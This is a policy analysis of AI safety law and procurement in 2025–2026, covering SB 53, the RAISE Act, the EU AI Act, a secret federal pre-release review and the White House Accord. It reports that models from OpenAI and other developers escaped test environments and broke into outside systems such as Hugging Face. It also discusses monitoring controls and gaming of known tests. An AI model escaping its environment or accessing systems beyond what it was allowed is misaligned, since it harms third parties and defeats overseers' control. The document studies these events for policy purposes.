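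The episode also shows that officials can use purchasing power for whatever aim they have, in this case to remove a developer's restrictions. The department could reasonably answer that a weapon system which might refuse an order is unsafe for the troops who rely on it. But people who want the government to promote safety through contracts have to consider that the next official may define safety differently.

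Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the appeals court's decision could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A group of 38 people who work in AI had warned the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Such reluctance matters for testing by agreement, which depends on developers telling officials about their models' faults. Anthropic's dispute was over public statements and a contract term, not a confidential test result, but a cautious company might not rely on that distinction.

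An ordinary safety condition, such as a testing requirement announced in advance and applied to every bidder, would be easier to defend in court than Hegseth's ban was. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier, and the appeals court thought the department could legitimately exclude a supplier that refused an essential contract term.

The 2018 law could itself become a safety tool. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government can now use it against American suppliers that have no hostile intent. A department could perhaps use it to exclude a model whose training had given it hidden or unreliable behaviour. But the law protects the government's own information systems, so it would probably not cover a model that served an agency well but also helped a stranger make a weapon.

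## 2025 and 2026: binding laws in California, New York and the European Union

Federal purchasing conditions apply only to companies that want federal business, directly or through a contractor. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that cover the largest AI developers whether or not they sell to a government. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, but the other two are already in force, so their early results can be compared with those of the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

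| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | "Large frontier developers"; key definitions follow California's | Providers of the most advanced models |
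| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and reports on models | A summary of the content used for training |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
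| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, as a compromise based on transparency. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and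 use when they write later rules.

The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.

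The company must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a framework promises a month of outside testing before every release, and the company releases a model after a week of testing, it would face criticism under the Seoul pledge but could face a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, even though no law requires a month of testing. A materially false statement about its compliance would also break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

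A company can still lower its own standard, because nobody has to approve changes to a framework. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a literal reading, the company in the example could cut its testing period to a week, release the model the next day and explain the change three weeks later.

One provision of California's law could make voluntary federal guidance on incident reporting enforceable. If the guidance is about as strict as California's rules, or stricter, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow it instead. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to follow the guidance violates California law.

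### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk notes that New York, like California, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

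California and New York differ mainly in who can update the rules. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write regulations. California's SB 53 only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature, though earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the law's key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York also planned shorter reporting deadlines and higher penalties for repeated violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which predates the final amendments.

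### The EU's voluntary code and the law beneath it

The EU AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

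The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one accepted way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to obey the Act and must show regulators that it complies in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. (A newer code on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories, is separate.)

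Under this arrangement, a careless company cannot opt out of its legal duties. Meta gave up a convenient way to prove compliance but remained bound by them.

The AI Office can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. It can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). No American agency has comparable powers over AI models in general.

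### Publishing a framework under a pledge and under a law

| | Seoul pledge, 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish | 20 companies that chose to sign | Every large developer above the thresholds |
| If a company publishes nothing | Criticism | Up to $1 million |
| If it breaks its framework | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation |
| If it weakens its framework | It should publish its reasons | It must publish its reasons within 30 days |
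| What the framework must achieve | Keep risks below the company's own thresholds, or stop | Whatever the company writes |

SB 53 does not cover companies that have never trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would not necessarily have made the eight Seoul signatories that had not published their promised frameworks do so. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that the biggest American developers had already published frameworks, but found that developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public.

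SB 53 therefore probably had little effect on how many companies have a framework. It matters more for whether companies follow the frameworks they have. In one respect it requires less than the Seoul pledge did, since a company can obey SB 53 without promising to stop developing a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an accusation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier for each danger. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

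OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, and said the legal document explained how its existing practices met regulatory requirements. That might be a good answer for hacking, which both frameworks cover, but it is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the voluntary framework has no assessment for it.

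The accusation is not a legal finding. If a court agreed with it and counted one violation per release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. But the Midas Project was able to make its case by comparing OpenAI's public documents, and the attorney general can act on the accusation. Outsiders who checked the White House commitments seldom had such clear evidence.

### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

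California did not require a report on the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law requires reports on four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
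- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

A developer therefore does not have to report that its model broke into another company if nobody was hurt. Nor does it have to tell the state that the weights of a leading model were stolen, unless someone was killed or injured. This gap is surprising because protecting weights was one of the main promises developers made in 2023.

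The EU did no better at first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The incident changed several people's positions. OpenAI, which had raised concerns about SB 53 while it was a bill, asked California in August to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including some of the ideas he had vetoed in 2024.

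CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the recommendations published on 18 November. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. Independent auditors would have to test models, and the state might choose each company's auditor. Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the changes within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December.

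On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws also asked the leading companies to negotiate a voluntary safety pact among themselves, with outside verification. They said the pact could not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, making two kinds of claim that are much older than frontier AI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition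 Law.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

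Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins on that point, a company's voluntary promises could carry legal risk even where no AI law applies. That would give outsiders a way to enforce pledges, but companies might respond by promising less.

### The EU's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent testing, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks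 with the office.

Those summaries had been legally required for a year, but the office could not yet enforce the requirement. Some of the 30 may not have been late, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply under the Act. Still, the number suggests that companies may treat a law that cannot yet be enforced much as they treat a voluntary pledge. The requests come before any formal proceedings, although a company can be fined for a misleading answer.

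### What a breach costs, and what compliance costs

The difference in maximum penalties is very large for a big developer. For a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue:

| Law | Maximum for one violation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.03% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% |

In the earlier example of the decision rule, keeping a promise to let outsiders test models cost a company $20 million a year. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 would not make keeping the promise worthwhile, even if the company were certain to be caught. A 10% chance of the EU's maximum fine would, because the expected loss is $30 million. California's law therefore has to rely more on publicity, the cost of defending a lawsuit, and the attorney general finding many violations at once.

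Compliance costs are harder to estimate. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the rules for high-risk systems would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. But the proposal did not include the duties for general-purpose models, so the estimate is a poor guide to a frontier developer's costs. SB 53 limits paperwork by letting companies put the required report in the system card they already publish with a model. The main expense is likely to be the testing and delay that a company's own framework requires, and the company largely sets those requirements itself.

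### Objections to the laws

The Trump administration's main complaint is that companies could face 50 different sets of state rules. So far the leading states have mostly copied one another, and SB 53 overrides local rules in California. A developer can also comply with several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The complaint would become stronger if New York's financial regulator used its new powers to set different rules, or if other states sought an emergency shutdown power like California's.

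Another objection is that laws become outdated. Liu warned that AI legislation can be out of date before it leaves committee. Less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, a serious incident fell outside its definitions. But voluntary frameworks become outdated too, as OpenAI's did in 2026. California can also adjust its 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, although changes recommended by the Department of Technology take effect only if the legislature passes them.

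Other critics of SB 53 think it is too weak. Only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, and in February 2026 the state had still not released its official system for reporting incidents, though companies could use interim contact details (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Winshell (2025) objected in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law's special protections cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees.

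The public also knows little about what companies report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027.

The weakest objection to SB 53 is that it burdens smaller firms. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not need a framework, and the law's civil penalties apply only to larger developers. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. The objection is stronger in the European Union, where even small providers of general-purpose models have documentation duties.

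### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), could not repeal state laws, so it directed federal officials to put pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
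- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Agencies would consider giving certain grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce it.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones.
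- White House advisers would draft a law to preempt conflicting state rules.

The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A disclosure law like SB 53 is easier to challenge on that ground than a law that regulates how companies test their models, although California had chosen disclosure as the milder option.

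The order also barred the White House advisers from proposing to override states' rules for their own AI purchases. Even if Congress passed the advisers' draft law, a state could probably still require safety tests for the models it buys.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to take no action on AI and tell the states not to act either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought his law would make a good national standard.

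The order did not stop the states with the most ambitious plans. New York finished its law three months later, Illinois passed its audit requirement, and Newsom signed dozens of AI bills in September 2026. These included AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The threat to federal grants may have had more effect on states that depend heavily on them, but this is hard to confirm because legislators who drop a bill for that reason have little incentive to say so.

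## June to September 2026: a voluntary federal review with unpublished terms

While the Trump administration was pressing states not to regulate AI, it began to review new AI models itself, mainly out of concern about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, which could help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos in April 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, models like this threw the administration's hands-off approach into disarray.

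### The cancelled signing

Trump called off the first signing ceremony for an order on model reviews after technology leaders had gathered at the White House, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation.

The earlier draft reportedly would have given officials 90 days with a model before its release. AI companies asked for 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30. These details come from Tech Jack Solutions, a website that relied on other news reports, so they are less certain than the order itself. The site also describes the 90-day review as mandatory, which is unconfirmed, and repeats reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called Trump before he withdrew the draft.

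A draft dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final order, included a discussion between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority.

### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June, sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with five parts:

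1. Officials design a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still developing will qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
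5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If partners receive a model on 1 October, officials can have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November.

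The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI might test it under a separate agreement. Section 3 also does not require a developer to fix a problem officials find, or to delay the model.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, so it reassured companies less than it might seem to. Section 5 preserves all agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

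### CAISI stops publishing

Within about a week of the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

The order had strengthened Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. NIST, CAISI's parent, had only a consulting role under Section 3. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI was among the companies that urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. The same people said White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of new testing agreements.

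### The export controls of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use them in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

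A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was serious. Anthropic understood the method to be asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not judge whether it was justified.

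Anthropic had let the US government, the British institute and several private groups test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Taking part in this voluntary testing did not protect the company from a compulsory order soon afterwards.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on two powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other to control items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. A customer of Anthropic with employees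 in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic said Fable would be available worldwide again the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether they were lawful.

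After an order like this, a company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary review has to consider the risk of a shutdown. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day. A five-day delay for the review would cost the company $50 million, and an 18-day shutdown would cost $180 million. If shutdowns were the only consideration, the company should accept the review when refusing would raise the chance of one by more than about 28 percentage points. A review that runs while the company finishes its own preparations might cause no delay, in which case even a small increase in that risk would be reason enough to take part.

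### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request

OpenAI's next release shows how this could work without an order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman told employees that access would start with 20 partners and that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI called its decision voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It had strong reasons to agree, because its main competitor's best models were still under export controls. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic shut its models down, so the letter to Anthropic did not start the cooperation, though it may have made refusal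 look more dangerous.

CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. By 8 July officials had agreed to a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (July 2026). OpenAI then made the model generally available, about two weeks after the limited launch. Officials had in effect decided when the public could use the model before they had finished the framework for making such decisions.

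### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings, chiefly through Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026).

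| | Executive order, June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Who carries out the review | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | Officials from several agencies |
| What the developer provides | Access for up to 30 days | A version as close to public release as possible |
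| How officials protect the model | Rules on confidentiality, security and insiders | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions once released |

The strangest part of the review is its exclusion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model or add safeguards to copies that people already have, so a check before release should be especially useful. Nolan pointed out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Including open-weight models would have let their American developers take part, though it would probably not have brought in Chinese developers, who have little reason to give the NSA their models early.

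The exclusion spares those American developers a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies outside the meeting had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not read. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised this problem on the morning of the briefing.

It is unclear whose access the framework limits. Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. That would be a significant safety measure, because companies use new models internally long before they release them, and an unreleased model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the limit applies only to government employees, it protects the developer's secrets but does not address the risks of internal use. Even on Nolan's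 reading, the limit would come late, because officials want models that are nearly ready for release.

### The review of Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a model reviewed after officials finished the framework. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed it. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He also called it productive.

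OpenAI released Astra later that month. CBS News noted that neither side had to publish the results or even disclose the review. The public therefore does not know how long officials had the model, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. OpenAI had already tightened security around Astra in August under its own safety framework, so stronger safeguards at launch would not show that the federal review worked.

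A list of government records also shows the scheme in use. It includes 28 documents, nearly all emails, in which officials told AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The documents date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

### What needs to be secret

The government has good reason to classify the tests. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that publishing the tests would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on known questions, which would make the results meaningless. According to TechRadar, the White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret.

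This reason applies much less to the standard a model has to meet. A medical board can publish the subjects and pass mark of its exam without publishing the questions. OpenAI's framework publicly describes the "critical" level for hacking without telling anyone how to carry out an attack. The government could describe in similar terms which abilities make a model "covered", who judges the results and what happens after a bad result.

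More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish its AI testing framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked for the standards, requirements and structure but accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* made a similar distinction, and warned that total secrecy lets people suspect that a company won approval through political connections.

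Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide. The government says the list comes from confidential customer lists, and publishing it might also show thieves where to look for a powerful model. But early access is valuable, and officials who choose the recipients privately can favour their friends. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reduce that risk without naming anyone.

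The administration's explanation for keeping the framework secret has changed. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. In August an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. It sued on 1 September, arguing in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

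On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It now cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework, and warned in its letter of "grave damage". The framework may contain more sensitive details than the official implied in August, or the government may have claimed more secrecy than it needs. A judge could examine the document privately to find out.

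### Hidden licensing or no real check

Adam Thierer, who generally opposes regulation, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could become more burdensome than Biden's policy. The events of June support his view, since Anthropic had to turn off two models and OpenAI waited for officials to agree before it released GPT-5.6 widely.

Others thought the scheme too weak. The Congressional Research Service warned that 30 days might be too short to find some risks, and that officials might define covered models too narrowly. Hickok objected that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public could question its work.

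These criticisms are compatible. A developer that refuses the review may face no consequences if officials are not worried about its model. If they are worried, they can impose export controls without publishing a standard or giving the company a hearing. The pressure on a company therefore depends heavily on its relations with a few officials. A week after the controls on Anthropic's models began, Trump was asked whether the company was a threat to national security and replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," according to Axios (2026). He praised its chief executive for responding quickly. In September Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", as quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

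A licensing law could be fairer to developers than this if it gave them published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. It could also be slower, and it would apply to companies whose models raise no concerns. When Anthropic complied with the June letter, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

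## September to December 2026: the White House Accord and the bills before Congress

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Mascellino mentions four such cases at Anthropic. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he had resigned partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell worldwide, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The White House responded by asking companies for another promise, while members of Congress worked on bills.

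### OpenAI asks for compulsory tests

OpenAI had called for binding rules before these disclosures. It published its proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, and wrote that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". The company had changed its position considerably since it proposed a voluntary partnership in March 2025:

| | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
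| Government tests | Voluntary | Compulsory before public release for the most capable models, once CAISI can run them |
| Outside audits | Not part of the deal | Every year for large frontier developers |
| Lawsuits | Protection for companies that take part | No blanket protection |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden in return for voluntary cooperation | Overridden once a federal law covers the same risks |
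| Federal purchasing | An easier route to contracts | No federal use of frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation |

The last row describes the kind of purchasing condition that agencies had so far failed to adopt. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to certify outside assessors, who would periodically check how much AI was speeding up AI development and how companies used powerful models internally.

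The proposal has large exceptions. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it, and the developer would only have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI is a small office, so that could happen often. OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents also covered only "deployed models", which might have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later, because it happened during a test.

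OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a federal law, because it would replace state frontier safety laws with a single set of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the Illinois audit bill in May, and OpenAI cited the need for a national standard, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the June proposal came out the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The proposal may still have been sincere, but this context explains why a company might want to be regulated and also want to choose the regulations.

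Anthropic had also called for compulsory tests in June, but it went further and wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe release. The two leading developers agreed that Congress should require tests but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails.

### The four layers of the Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, about two weeks after reports that senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models. The timing fits the theory of regulatory threat, but the companies had little reason to fear a new federal law that year, because Trump had said on 14 September that existing law already gave officials adequate tools.

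The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It sets out four layers of control for a company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and aim to stop models from hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly.
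2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino describes these as things companies "should" do, which sounds more like advice than a promise. The ending is firmer, because the signatories wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone required it.

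National Law Review lists what the page leaves out. The page sets no penalty and names no agency to supervise the companies. It has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor or how auditors should test, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do about a serious finding, so a company could apparently release a model while still working on the problem.

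A less obvious weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company's control records every attempt by a model to reach an outside system but stops none of them. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, and the company would pass that part of its audit.

Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, warned that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to examine only a few risks, or judge controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a financial interest in stricter standards for auditors. But her examples are realistic, because the same conflicts arise in financial auditing.

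The people involved disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called it only "a start". It also cites a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff who noticed the danger. An internal team like the one in the Accord would help only if it could take its concerns past the executives, which is the purpose of the board committee.

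### How the Accord compares with the 2023 commitments

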